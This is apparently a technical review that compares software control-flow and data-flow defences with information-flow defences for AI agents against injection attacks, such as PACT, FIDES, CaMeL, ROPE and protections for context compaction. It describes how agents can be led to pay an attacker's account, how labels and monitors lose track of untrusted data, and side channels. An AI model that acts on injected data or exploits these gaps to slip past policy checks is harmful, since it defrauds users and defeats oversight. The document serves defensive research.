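| Program | Did the bug give control of memory? | Arbitrary code without a shadow stack | Arbitrary code with a shadow stack |
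|---|---|---|---|
| nginx | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apache | No | Yes | Yes |
| smbclient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wireshark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xpdf | Not tested | Yes | No |
| MySQL client | Not tested | Yes | No |

They concluded that powerful attacks remained possible in five of the six programs. Apache was the exception because its bug was useful only for changing a function pointer, and CFI left the pointer no useful target. For the two "yes" entries for Apache, they assumed a different bug that does give control of memory. They also assumed control of memory for Xpdf and MySQL, because they couldn't reproduce the public attacks. The evidence is therefore stronger for nginx, smbclient and Wireshark than for Xpdf and MySQL.

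Adding a shadow stack prevented arbitrary code execution in three of the six programs. In nginx, a master process launches other programs, while separate worker processes handle requests from the internet. No permitted path in a worker leads to the code that launches programs, and a shadow stack stops an attacker from reaching it through false returns. An attacker could still make nginx send out any file it could read.

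The smbclient program is at the other extreme. It carries out typed commands on a file server, so an attacker who controls its memory can supply any command and do anything to the server's files that the user could. Carlini and colleagues concluded that CFI provides essentially no value for a program like this. An AI agent with a general command-line tool is in a similar position, because one permitted call can carry almost any attack in its argument.

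### Arbitrary computation on permitted paths

Chen and colleagues' attacks each changed a few values to get one result. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could perform arbitrary computation through a few powerful library functions, mainly the standard one for printing text. A defender could restrict those functions, as nginx's developers had already done by writing their own version of the printing function.

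*Data-Oriented Programming* (Hu, Shinde and colleagues, 2016) showed that attackers don't need any particular function. It proved that data-only attacks, in the usual broad sense, can be Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. A single memory error can be enough to start such an attack.

As in ROP, the attacker combines small operations that the program already contains. Unlike ROP gadgets, data-oriented gadgets must be on a path the program normally follows, so the attack never leaves the control-flow graph or changes a code pointer.

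This requirement makes gadgets harder to find, but Hu and colleagues still found 7,518 of them in nine real programs, along with 5,052 loops that might be used to run them in sequence. An attacker could reach 1,273 of the gadgets through known bugs. Eight of the nine programs had the gadgets needed for arbitrary computation, and the researchers confirmed that they could build Turing-complete attacks on two. They built these attacks partly by hand because there were too many possible combinations to search automatically. The gadget and loop counts therefore don't measure how many working attacks exist.

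Researchers demonstrated three complete attacks on ProFTPD, an FTP server. One leaked the server's private encryption key, even though the system had randomised the key's location in memory. Another used more than 700 exchanges with the server to turn it into a bot that took commands from the attacker.

In the third attack, Hu and colleagues changed the permissions on memory that should have been read-only. The CFI proof assumes that a program can't change its own code, and this attack breaks that assumption without making a forbidden transfer. Once the code is writable, an attacker can overwrite the checks and go back to conventional attacks. Hu and colleagues confirmed that this could defeat implementations such as bin-CFI. If a program contains legitimate code that can change memory permissions, an attacker may therefore be able to disable the CFI checks while staying within the control-flow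 graph.

### Checking the data as well as the path

If the sequence of steps can't reveal an attack, a defender has to look at the data. *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* (Castro, Costa and Harris, 2006) does this with a data-flow graph. Before the program runs, the compiler works out which instructions may legitimately have written each value the program reads. While the program runs, added code keeps a table of which instruction last wrote to each memory location.

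Let *w*(*m*) be the last instruction to write to memory location *m*, and let *S*(*r*) be the set of instructions whose values read *r* may use. When *r* reads from *m*, the check requires

*w*(*m*) ∈ *S*(*r*)

The example is based on the SSH bug. One line of the program sets the login flag to "no" at the start, and another sets it to "yes" after a successful login. Only those two lines belong in the set of allowed writers. If an oversized message overwrites the flag, the last writer is the code that received the message, so the program stops when it next reads the flag. CFI would miss this because the attack doesn't change any code pointers.

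The compiler includes every write that might be legitimate, just as a control-flow graph includes every transfer that might be. The check therefore never stops a correct program, but it can miss attacks. In the 2006 version, the compiler didn't distinguish between fields in the same data structure, so a buffer could overflow into a sensitive field beside it without triggering the check.

Checking data also adds a lot of overhead, because programs read and write memory constantly. On demanding benchmark programs, data-flow integrity increased running time by an average of 44% or 103%, depending on how much of the data it covered, and memory use by about 50%. It slowed a web server less, raising response time by only 0.1% but reducing maximum throughput by 23%.

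Full memory safety would stop the attacks of Chen, Carlini, Hu and their colleagues by preventing the memory corruption they rely on. Hu and colleagues cite an average slowdown of 116% for one combination of tools that provides it for C. Safer dialects of C existed in 2005, but Chen and colleagues noted that moving a large program to one could take a lot of work.

In 2006, Castro and colleagues knew of no data-only attacks outside research, but they expected them to become common as control-flow defences spread. *Exploitation Techniques and Defenses for Data-Oriented Attacks* (Cheng, Liljestrand and colleagues, 2019) said the threat had still "not been adequately addressed". *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (2025) reviews several newer attacks that an earlier survey of memory corruption had missed.

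### The right plan with the wrong account

In the invoice example, an honest invoice and a false one produce the same four steps. If the account belongs to an attacker, the plan runs as written and the attacker gets the money.

This is a data-only attack in Carlini and colleagues' narrow sense, with tool calls in place of instructions. A monitor that checks only the order of the calls can't block the attack without also blocking the legitimate payment. When Girrens and Wang introduce SPA, they describe the same class of failure, in which a fixed plan can still pass an attacker's values to a sensitive tool.

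SPA's information-flow check addresses this, but the agent completes fewer tasks. With the check on, no attack succeeded in Girrens and Wang's AgentDojo test, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. On their own version of the benchmark, in which later requests reuse earlier results, 0.2% of attacks succeeded and task completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. They attribute most of this drop to legitimate plans that used outside data in a sensitive call.

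An attacker has fewer opportunities for control-flow bending in a fixed plan than in a program. Progent's looser rules allow more opportunities than a fixed plan does, so an attacker might be able to combine permitted calls into a sequence that no legitimate email would trigger.

An attack with a false invoice also needs no bug. An FTP attacker has to find an error that lets outside data overwrite the stored user number, but the invoice agent is supposed to take the account number from the email. Data-flow integrity in its original form wouldn't help, because the account number was written by the step that is meant to write it. The agent's defender has to decide whether the source of that number was authorized to set it.

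Agents that people already use have the same weakness, so the pattern carries over from software. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested defences that held instruction injection to success rates of 0.0% to 0.7%. Against the same defences, attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time when the model mistook untrusted data for trusted data.

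### A separate rule for each argument

SPA applies one trust requirement to the whole tool call, which causes much of its loss of usefulness. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the boss. The page has to influence the body of the email, but it should not influence who receives it.

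A rule that treats the whole call as either trusted or untrusted can't distinguish an honest email, with a recipient from the user and a body from a web page, from a malicious one with both from the page. Both emails contain untrusted data, so the rule must either block the honest one along with the malicious one or allow both. Fan and colleagues prove that any monitor of this kind must make one of these mistakes in such cases.

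Their system, PACT, keeps argument-level provenance, a record of where each value in a call came from. It also gives every argument one of six roles:

- **Target:** where the action is directed, such as a recipient, web address or bank account.
- **Command:** something the tool will execute.
- **Credential:** a password or other secret.
- **Content:** text that the tool carries, such as a message or report.
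- **Selector:** a value that picks out an object.
- **Control:** a setting that changes how the tool behaves.

Each role has its own trust requirement. SPA compares the requirement *R*(*f*) of tool *f* with the least trusted of all its inputs. In the same notation, PACT's central check is

*Rᵢ*(*f*) ≤ *I*(*xᵢ*) for each argument *i*

PACT also checks for forbidden sources and unmet conditions. If several sources contribute to a value, PACT records all of them and gives the value the lowest trust level among them. Text from the web page can therefore go in the body of the email but not in the address line.

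Fan and colleagues first tested this rule on 17 small scenarios in which they supplied the correct origin of every value. PACT allowed every legitimate action and blocked every attack. Their simplified version of CaMeL also blocked every attack but allowed only a third of the legitimate actions. A simplified FIDES allowed two thirds of the legitimate actions and blocked 37.5% of the attacks. The simplified versions reproduce only how each system makes decisions, and the scenarios were designed around the distinction that PACT makes.

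The researchers then ran PACT on AgentDojo, where software had to work out the roles and origins. The table shows results for the three models they describe as the strongest they tested, none of which is current. PACT and CaMeL blocked every attack on all three.

| Model | Tasks completed with no defence | With CaMeL | With PACT | Attacks resisted with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% |
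| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% |

PACT recovered about half or more of the usefulness lost under CaMeL, which supports Fan and colleagues' argument about whole-call rules. The security result is less informative because PACT had very little to block and these attacks weren't designed to defeat it. The test had 27 attack tasks, so 96.3% means that only one succeeded without a defence, and 88.9% means that three did.

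Separate tests showed that PACT needs both the roles and the record of origins. Without roles, it allowed 40% of legitimate actions instead of 100%. It blocked 80% of attacks instead of 100% when it could not track origins across several tool calls.

PACT also has to assign the roles and origins correctly. On 20 real tools, it chose the right role 87.1% of the time and the right origin 77.4%. It treats doubtful cases as less trusted, so many of these errors block legitimate work instead of letting an attack through. Its formal guarantee covers only the decision it makes once the roles and origins are right.

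PACT would classify the invoice's account number as a target and block the payment because the number came from an email. It would block an honest invoice too. To allow honest payments, a defender can use PACT's most detailed setting, in which a trusted procedure certifies a value for a particular role. The certificate applies only to that role and doesn't erase the value's origin. The user needs this form of endorsement here because the account number is both the only argument that must come from outside and the most dangerous one.

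Fan and colleagues exclude two kinds of attack from PACT's guarantee. One is harmful text in an argument that may contain outside content, such as a false claim in the summary sent to the boss. The other is a call to a dangerous tool with only trusted constants as arguments. PACT can confirm that each argument has an acceptable source, but it doesn't check who decided to make the call.

### Authority for the effect and for the call

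Santos-Grueiro's Context-to-Execution Integrity covers the decision to make a tool call. Suppose a deployment tool has already updated a live system, and a line in an error log leads the agent to run the same update again. The tool and arguments may be legitimate, but nobody authorised a second update. Context-to-Execution Integrity therefore requires authority for each sensitive field, the effect of any content that the tool will interpret, and the invocation, meaning the act of making this call at this time.

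The rule for fields is

*W* ↛ *X* unless *W* → *D* → *X*

Here *W* is anything an outsider can write or influence, *X* is a protected field, and *D* is a narrow value that trusted code has checked and released for that field. Outside text can determine the field only through such a release. A similar rule prevents outside text from causing an invocation without a separate authorised release.

Effects need separate treatment because some content is useful only if an outsider has influenced it. When a coding agent fixes a bug, for example, the patch has to reflect what a stranger wrote in the bug report. Trusted code therefore works out exactly which files the patch would change and how, then checks those changes against a policy, which might forbid disabling automatic tests or writing secrets to a file.

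A gate made of ordinary code ties the approvals for the fields, the effect and the invocation to a single record of the action. If anything changes after the checks, the record no longer matches and the action doesn't run. Each approval works only once, so the agent can't reuse it to repeat the action. This closes the gap between check and use that Chen and colleagues exploited in the web server, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the tool.

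Santos-Grueiro measured what models proposed separately from what the gate allowed. In one test, four open-weight models produced 240 complete actions. Of these, 45 contained an unauthorised field and 16 were unauthorised invocations, but none of them ran. In another test, attack cases let the models choose between authorised and unauthorised actions, and the models chose an unauthorised one 196 times out of 300. So the gate's results don't depend on the models proposing only authorised actions.

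The two largest tests of complete tasks used AgentDojo and a set of coding tasks. Santos-Grueiro counted it as an escape whenever an unauthorised field, effect or invocation reached a tool.

| Test | Episodes | Tasks completed safely | Escapes observed through the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 720 | 199 | 0 |
| Coding tasks | 400 | 231 | 0 |

The 720 AgentDojo episodes cover six versions of the setup, and the full gate permitted 204 actions. Its clean record in that test is based only on those 204 actions. The 199 completions come from all six versions, so they don't give a success rate for the full system.

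In the coding results, 169 episodes didn't end in safe completion. Of these, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, and 61 because the proposed effect had no authorisation. In the remaining 35, the gate allowed an action that didn't complete the task.

To test whether all three kinds of authority were necessary, Santos-Grueiro built 20 attack cases and tried weaker designs on them. A design that checked only argument roles and origins stopped 12, while the full gate stopped all 20. Both allowed all six legitimate cases. The weaker design approximated the idea behind PACT but was not PACT itself, and Santos-Grueiro also chose the cases. The results show that checks on arguments can miss unauthorised invocations, but they don't measure how often real attackers would exploit this.

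The guarantee also has stated limits. Santos-Grueiro assumes that the tools and the software running the agent are trustworthy, that existing approvals are correct, and that every action with an outside effect goes through the gate. The system doesn't check whether an authorised patch is any good. It can also let a stranger's text into a comment as plain data, and that text might still mislead a person or another agent.

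The policies also take considerable work. An audit of policies for 24 tools covered 149 fields, 85 of them protected. It found 18 problems in the first version, half of them serious, including effects that nobody had marked for checking and approvals that relied on ordinary language. Santos-Grueiro fixed the problems that would have blocked use, but others writing their own policies could make similar mistakes.

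In the invoice example, code that checks only the format of the account number would let the attacker's number through, and the gate would pay that account. Checking the number against a list of trusted suppliers would catch the false account but wouldn't verify the amount, which also comes from the email. A dishonest supplier could give the correct account number and ask for twice what the user owes. To catch that, the agent would need to check the amount against a record the supplier couldn't change, such as the user's original order.

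## Can labels on untrusted data be relied on?

SPA, PACT and Context-to-Execution Integrity can block a false account number only if their labels correctly record where the number came from. These labels are a form of taint tracking, in which software marks data from untrusted sources and anything computed from it. Researchers have studied the technique in ordinary software since the 1970s, so its weaknesses are fairly well known.

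### Sources, propagation and sinks

Newsome and Song (2005), in *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits*, divide taint tracking into three decisions: which inputs to label, how the label spreads, and which uses of labelled data should raise an alarm. The labelled inputs are called sources, and the uses that the software checks are called sinks.

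The tool TaintCheck treats the network as the default source of untrusted data. If a program copies labelled data, the copy gets the label. The result of arithmetic gets the label if any byte of the inputs has one. The most important sinks are jumps.

In a buffer overflow, the bytes that overwrite the return address come from the network, so TaintCheck labels them as untrusted. When the function returns, TaintCheck detects the label on the return address and reports an attack.

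TaintCheck checks where a jump's destination address came from, so unlike CFI, it needs no control-flow graph. If the attacker supplied the address, it can catch even a jump that CFI would allow. Users can also add security-sensitive variables as sinks, which lets it detect some data-only attacks.

### How labels combine

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, set out the standard rule for combining labels. The paper is about keeping secrets, but the same mathematics works for trust. Every piece of information belongs to a security class, and *A* → *B* means that information in class *A* may flow into class *B*. Anything computed from both classes belongs to their join, *A* ⊕ *B*, which must satisfy two conditions:

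- *A* → *A* ⊕ *B* and *B* → *A* ⊕ *B*
- if *A* → *C* and *B* → *C*, then *A* ⊕ *B* → *C*

The join of two classes is the least restrictive class that both may flow into. In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A report that draws on medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both. A set of classes ordered this way is a lattice.

With trust labels, data may flow from trusted to untrusted but not back, so a mixture of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. SPA computes this join when it takes the lowest trust level among a tool call's inputs.

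If each operation obeys Denning's flow rules, any sequence of those operations obeys them too. CFI lacks this advantage, because a sequence of permitted jumps can still break a program's intended logic. But the advantage holds only if the labels capture every flow of information, including flows that don't copy any data.

### How a branch loses the label

Suppose *y* is a single untrusted bit. If a program runs `x := y`, taint tracking copies the label along with the value. The program can get the same result another way:

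```
if y = 1 then x := 1 else x := 0
```

Now *x* always equals *y*, but the program assigned only its own constants, 1 and 0, so a tracker that follows only copying and arithmetic leaves *x* unlabelled. This is an implicit flow, where one value influences another through a decision instead of by being copied. A programmer can move any amount of data this way, one bit at a time, by putting such a line in a loop.

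Denning describes J. S. Fenton's remedy, which is to label the program counter as well. While the program is inside a branch that depends on *y*, the program counter has *y*'s label, and so does every value the program assigns there. SPA's *I*(*pc*) does the same for steps in an agent's plan.

Fenton also found a program that defeats this remedy when labels can change as the program runs. Here *a* is the labelled value:

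```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

| | When *a* is true | When *a* is false |
|---|---|---|
| First test | Fails, so *c* stays false with no label | Succeeds, so *c* becomes true and gets *a*'s label |
| Second test | Succeeds, so *b* becomes true with no label | Fails, so *b* stays false with no label |

In both cases *b* ends up equal to *a* and has no label. When *a* is true, the program leaves *c* unchanged, which reveals the value of *a* without an assignment for the tracker to record. Denning's own solution, which requires code the compiler can analyse, was to have the compiler work out which variables a branch could change and add instructions that label them even if the branch doesn't run.

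### Success with honest programs

Taint tracking nevertheless worked very well against the attacks of its time. *Secure Program Execution via Dynamic Information Flow Tracking* (Suh, Lee and colleagues, 2004) simulated a processor that keeps a one-bit label for each byte of memory. The processor stops a program that uses data labelled untrusted as an instruction, a jump destination or an address to write to.

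It stopped all 20 buffer overflow attacks in a published test set. The best tool in an earlier comparison on that set had caught half. It raised no false alarms while starting Debian Linux or running network applications and 20 benchmark programs, and in simulation it slowed programs by an average of 1.1%. TaintCheck also raised no false alarms in its tests, but it works in software and slowed servers by a factor of 1.5 to 40.

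Both systems ignore branches. Suh and colleagues explain that tracking them would label the entire state of the program and set off an alarm at every later operation. They considered the omission safe because an attacker needs to produce a particular address, and programs don't normally build addresses out of branches.

Labels can spread too far even without branches. Programs often use a number from the input to pick a jump destination from a table, after checking that the number is in range. Strict tracking would label the destination as untrusted and stop a legitimate program. Suh and colleagues therefore drop the label when a program adds an untrusted offset to a trusted address, assuming the program has already checked the range. This prevents false alarms, but it also removes the label from any input that a program translates through a look-up table. They acknowledge that an attacker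 might exploit this gap together with another bug.

### Failure with hostile programs

Suh and colleagues assumed the program might be buggy but was not malicious, so an attacker would control only the input and couldn't add branches to the code to remove a label. *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment* (Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar, 2008) considers malware, whose author can add as many of these branches as necessary.

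One of their targets was a method for detecting bots, programs that carry out a remote attacker's commands. The method looks for network data that reaches the arguments of sensitive system calls, such as the name of a file to open. A malware author can evade it with a few lines of code like those above.

Tracking how untrusted data affects a program's branches makes evasion harder, but it also flags harmless programs. A stock ticker might read one letter from the network and use it to decide whether to open a text file or a picture file. Because network data determines which file it opens, the ticker looks like a bot. Even a program that checks its input for errors before saving it would be flagged. The developers of a trusted program can annotate it to allow such flows, but a defender can't rely on malware's author to do so.

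To catch every implicit flow in a hostile program, the defender has to assume that everything the program writes depends on everything it has read. Cavallaro and colleagues point out that tracking data inside the program is then pointless, because a single label for the whole program would work equally well.

### Labelling what a model writes

A language model's output poses a problem similar to that of malware. Any text in the prompt may affect any word of the answer, and the model has no readable list of branches to analyse. Microsoft's FIDES therefore labels each answer with the join of the labels on everything in the prompt. Once the model reads a single email from a stranger, all its later answers are labelled untrusted.

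*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper that introduces FIDES, calls this rule sound but possibly too conservative. Some researchers have tried to identify which messages influenced an answer and regenerate it from those alone, so that it can have a less restrictive label, but FIDES doesn't use this method. Software that monitors only tool calls can't determine which messages influenced a call because, as Narisetty and colleagues point out, the model may turn untrusted text into a trusted-looking argument in its hidden reasoning.

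### How FIDES keeps the planner trusted

FIDES avoids much of the problem by limiting what its main model, the planner, reads. The planner chooses each tool call after the previous one finishes, instead of writing a fixed plan. Ordinary software keeps labels on every message, tool result and argument.

Each label has an integrity part, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality part, which is the set of people who may read the data. When FIDES combines two sources, it labels the result as readable only by people who may read both. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of the two.

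When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label on each field with the label on the conversation so far. If a field would make the conversation less trusted, FIDES stores it in a hidden variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner might therefore see an email's date but not its subject or body. This resembles the dual-model pattern, except that FIDES leaves trusted data visible.

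The planner can use a hidden variable in three ways:

- **Pass it to a tool.** The software fills in the value, which keeps its own label.
- **Inspect it.** The planner reads the value, and the conversation takes on its label.
- **Ask a quarantined model about it.** The answer goes into another hidden variable with the join of the labels on everything the model read.

The planner can also require the quarantined model's answer to have a fixed form, such as a yes or no answer or one item from a list. FIDES adds the form to the label and ranks forms by how much information they can carry. A policy can then allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted free text, since one bit is too small to contain an instruction.

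For example, a user might ask the agent to read three emails and add an event to the calendar if one of them requests a meeting. The emails go into hidden variables, and the quarantined model outputs yes or no for whether there is a request. The planner inspects only that output. If it is yes, the planner calls the quarantined model to extract the details into another hidden variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool. An email's author can influence whether an event appears and what it contains, but can't give the planner a new task.

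Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. The paper proposes two basic rules. A consequential action may go ahead only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. Data may go to a set of recipients *R* only if they all belong to *S*, the set of people allowed to read it:

*R* ⊆ *S*

A policy can require one rule or both. With the confidentiality rule alone, a stranger's text might still cause the agent to send an unwanted email, but the email couldn't reveal anything its recipients weren't allowed to know.

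### What FIDES guarantees

The paper proves that this kind of tracking can enforce explicit secrecy. This means that if the agent takes the same sequence of steps on two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, the results also differ only in their secrets, so an outsider sees the same thing in both cases.

The definition holds the agent's steps fixed, so it doesn't cover implicit flows, where an outsider might learn something from which steps the agent chose. According to the paper, preventing these flows would essentially require FIDES to ban every tool that writes public data once the agent had used a tool that might read a secret. The paper describes this as too restrictive.

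Implicit flows have already caused leaks in a plan-constrained agent. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system, one through an indirect dependency and one through an error an attacker could trigger. This failure pattern therefore carries over from software to agents, at least for secrets.

### How FIDES performed

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, after the researchers corrected cases they thought the benchmark had scored wrongly. With policy checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent, so the checks alone were enough for security in this test. The hidden variables mainly helped the agent stay useful.

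The next table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The results are for OpenAI's o1, an old model but the stronger of the two tested.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

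The third column shows how much usefulness an agent loses when everything it reads affects its label. FIDES recovered a good part of the loss except in travel, where the policy allowed many of the tools the agent needed even after it had read untrusted text. In banking, many of the remaining failures were on tasks that told the agent to follow instructions in a file. Reading the file made the conversation untrusted, and the policy then blocked the payment. The tested version didn't strictly enforce the form of the quarantined model's answers, so these results don't show how well strict enforcement works.

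The perfect security score also depended on how the researchers chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted.

The tested policy was also looser than the paper's basic rule. It required any call that sent money to come from a trusted conversation, but allowed the call's arguments to be untrusted. In the invoice example, FIDES could keep the email hidden, have the quarantined model extract a false account number, and send money to that account without breaking the policy. FIDES can enforce a stricter rule for each argument, much as PACT does.

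### Who assigns the first label?

If the first label is wrong, the propagation rules spread the mistake. Narisetty and colleagues found initial labeling under-specified in every system they surveyed. Systems usually treat the user's input as trusted, so text the user pastes from a stranger's website gets the user's label.

Structured data can mislead too. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's subject line but treated its amount as trusted. The planner classified a large amount as suspicious and changed the password, which the policy allowed. The sender of a payment normally chooses both the amount and the subject line, so in a real bank, trusting the amount could let a stranger influence the decision.

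Marking everything from outside as untrusted can instead make legitimate tasks fail. In another task, the user wanted a password reset link from the inbox, and FIDES couldn't return the right one because its labels didn't distinguish trusted senders from others.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) assigns labels using evidence that an attacker can't forge through the text itself. It trusts three origins: the user's request, authenticated sources that the user named, and protected records of the user's own actions, such as completed orders. If the user asks the agent to follow Alice's email, ROPE relies on the mail system's authentication of the sender, so Alice's name in the text of a message isn't enough.

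Before a task begins, ROPE uses a model that sees only trusted input to decide which origins may supply each sensitive argument. Ordinary code then checks that the argument's value appears in full in text from an accepted origin. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 46.7% for an undefended agent and 6.7% for Progent. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against ROPE and 49.6% of the time against the undefended agent.

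This is an improvement for tasks that depend on outside material. If the user names the supplier, ROPE could accept an account number from the supplier's authenticated email and reject one from a stranger. But it can't detect whether a thief has taken over the supplier's email account. ROPE also trusts the user's entire request, including anything the user has pasted into it.

### Labels lost in storage and summaries

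A label also has to last as long as the data it describes. Denning showed in 1976 how software can lose a label between processes. If one process runs the first test in Fenton's program and another runs the second, the second process starts with a fresh label and keeps no record of what influenced the first. Ma and colleagues guard against a similar loss in agents. Before an agent can write a value into a record that ROPE will later trust, the value must come from the platform or pass ROPE's origin check. Otherwise a stranger's account number could become trusted just by being saved.

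Labels can also be lost in long conversations. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the agent's software has a model replace the earlier part with a summary, a process called context compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. In all of them, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user.

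That placement matters for a defence such as Progent, which bases its policy on what the user asked for. In Progent's own integrations, a model derives the policy once per session. When the researchers had the model derive a new policy for each request, the agent completed 68% of later tasks, up from 12%.

In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. The policy generator treats this as the user's request and writes a policy that permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker, which Progent then correctly enforces.

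Better summaries only partly solve the problem. When leading models wrote summaries, they often flagged planted instructions but rarely flagged false data. In one test, the user had stated whom to pay, and an attacker's notice gave a different account number as a plain fact. When the user later asked to pay the rent, policies based on the user's own words never allowed payment to the attacker's account, while policies based on the summary allowed it in 91% of cases with one policy generator and 59% with another.

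Fei and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. Suppose a system sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it. Let *p_L* be the probability that it accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p_A* the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. Then

*p_L* − *p_A* ≤ TV(*P_L*, *P_A*)

*P_L* and *P_A* are the probability distributions of the text in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much they differ, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that don't overlap. If the imitation is perfect, the right side is 0, and the system must accept the false value at least as often as the true one. A planted command is easier to catch because ordinary bank records don't contain commands.

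Their solution keeps the summary for the agent but gives the policy generator only the user's original messages. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives and copies the message unchanged across compaction. It then checks that every message is genuine and in order, and that none is missing. If a check fails, the new policy permits nothing, so an attacker can block the agent but can't write its policy. With this protection, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes.

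This scheme still treats text that the user pastes in as the user's own. The scheme also doesn't help when the user asks the agent to take a value from a document, as in "pay the invoice in my inbox", because the account number isn't in the user's messages. Fei and colleagues prove that their limit applies again in that case, unless the defender authenticates the document's source.

They didn't test FIDES. Under its rules, a summary would take the join of the labels on everything the summarising model had read. If the model had read a stranger's text, the summary would be untrusted, and the agent couldn't mistake it for the user's request. But the software that stores the summary would have to keep the label, and an untrusted summary could block much of the agent's later work.

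### Letting untrusted data through

Strict labels eventually block something the user wants, so useful agents need endorsement. Some systems, including CaMeL, ask the user to approve such actions. Narisetty and colleagues object that this relies on human judgement again, which an attacker can try to manipulate, and that people tire of approving requests. They think the deepest open problem in the field is working out which tasks of this kind can be made secure at all.

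FIDES's short answers are a form of endorsement that doesn't need a person, but their labels don't track how much information the answers carry together. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so twenty answers have the same label as one, even though they can carry twenty bits. The loop that copies a value one bit at a time exploits the same weakness in software. *Trident* addresses this by keeping a running count of bits, but even a single bit may be enough for an attacker if it decides whether the agent pays an invoice.

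## Why did measures of strength mislead?

bin-CFI's designers reported that it removed about 99% of the places to which an attacker could redirect a program's execution, but the remaining 1% was enough for the attacks of 2014. Designers of agent defences now report similar figures, such as a near-zero attack success rate on a benchmark.

### Counting destinations

Zhang and Sekar's measure for bin-CFI was average indirect target reduction (AIR). Suppose a program has *S* bytes of code and *n* indirect transfers, and let *Tⱼ* be the set of destinations that CFI permits for transfer *j*. Payer, in *Control-Flow Hijacking*, writes the formula as

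AIR = (1/*n*) Σ (1 − |*Tⱼ*| / *S*)

Here |*Tⱼ*| is the number of destinations in the set, and the sum covers all *n* transfers. Without CFI, an attacker could aim an indirect transfer at any byte of code, so |*Tⱼ*| equals *S* and AIR is 0%.

Carlini and colleagues calculated that an AIR of 99% still leaves about 100,000 destinations in a program with 10 MB of code, and a ROP attack needs only a handful of gadgets. Burow, Carr and colleagues calculated that even an AIR of 99.9% leaves 1,841 destinations in a C library with 1.8 MB of code, which is probably enough for any attack.

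AIR scores are high partly because the formula divides by the number of bytes of code. Payer gives the example of a policy that lets an indirect transfer go to any function the C library exports. The library has 2,102 such functions in 1,864,888 bytes, so AIR is 99.9%, yet the policy still permits the functions that return-into-libc attacks relied on.

The average can also hide one dangerous transfer. Suppose a program has a million bytes of code and 100 indirect transfers. CFI restricts 99 of them to a single destination each but lets the last one reach 50,000. AIR is then 99.95%, although an attacker who controls the last transfer has many destinations to choose from.

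Some researchers instead measured gadget reduction, the percentage of gadgets that an attacker can no longer reach through a permitted transfer. Carlini and colleagues object that this metric counts all gadgets as equally useful, when an attacker may need only a few particular ones.

AIR wasn't much use for comparing designs either, because almost all of them scored above 99%. *HCIC* (2018) describes a design that lets each return go only to its own caller. This rule is far stricter than bin-CFI's, but the design's AIR, at above 99.8%, was less than one percentage point higher. The paper presented that score as evidence of strength three years after Carlini and colleagues published their criticism.

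### Better counts and a simple test

Burow, Carr and colleagues proposed a measure that divides the number of target classes by the size of the largest one. A target class is a group of destinations that a CFI check treats as equivalent. A defense with many small classes therefore scores better than one with a few large classes.

In the sort2 program, the labels 17, 23 and 55 make three classes, and the largest has two destinations, so the new score is 3/2, or 1.5. Merging all five destinations under one label would reduce it to 1/5, or 0.2. In a large program, this difference would barely change AIR. But the new score would stay at 1.5 if gt, which shares label 17 with lt, were replaced by a function that deletes files.

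Later researchers tried other measures. *Analyzing Control Flow Integrity with LLVM-CFI* (2019) reports how many call targets remain, without averaging. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Binary-Level CFI Techniques* (2024) describes measures of how far a vulnerable instruction is from a system call, and argues that earlier measures are poorly suited to comparing defences for compiled programs.

Burow, Carr and colleagues acknowledged that their measure was imperfect and that the best test would be to have people attack each design. They didn't attempt this because the results would depend on who the attackers were, which programs they chose and how the researchers combined their findings.

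Carlini and colleagues suggested a smaller version, the Basic Exploitation Test. The evaluator writes a short program with a realistic bug, protects it with the CFI design, chooses an attacker's goal and tries to achieve it. If the attack works, the design is insecure, because a larger program would give an attacker more to use. If the attack fails, the design may still be insecure, since another attack might work.

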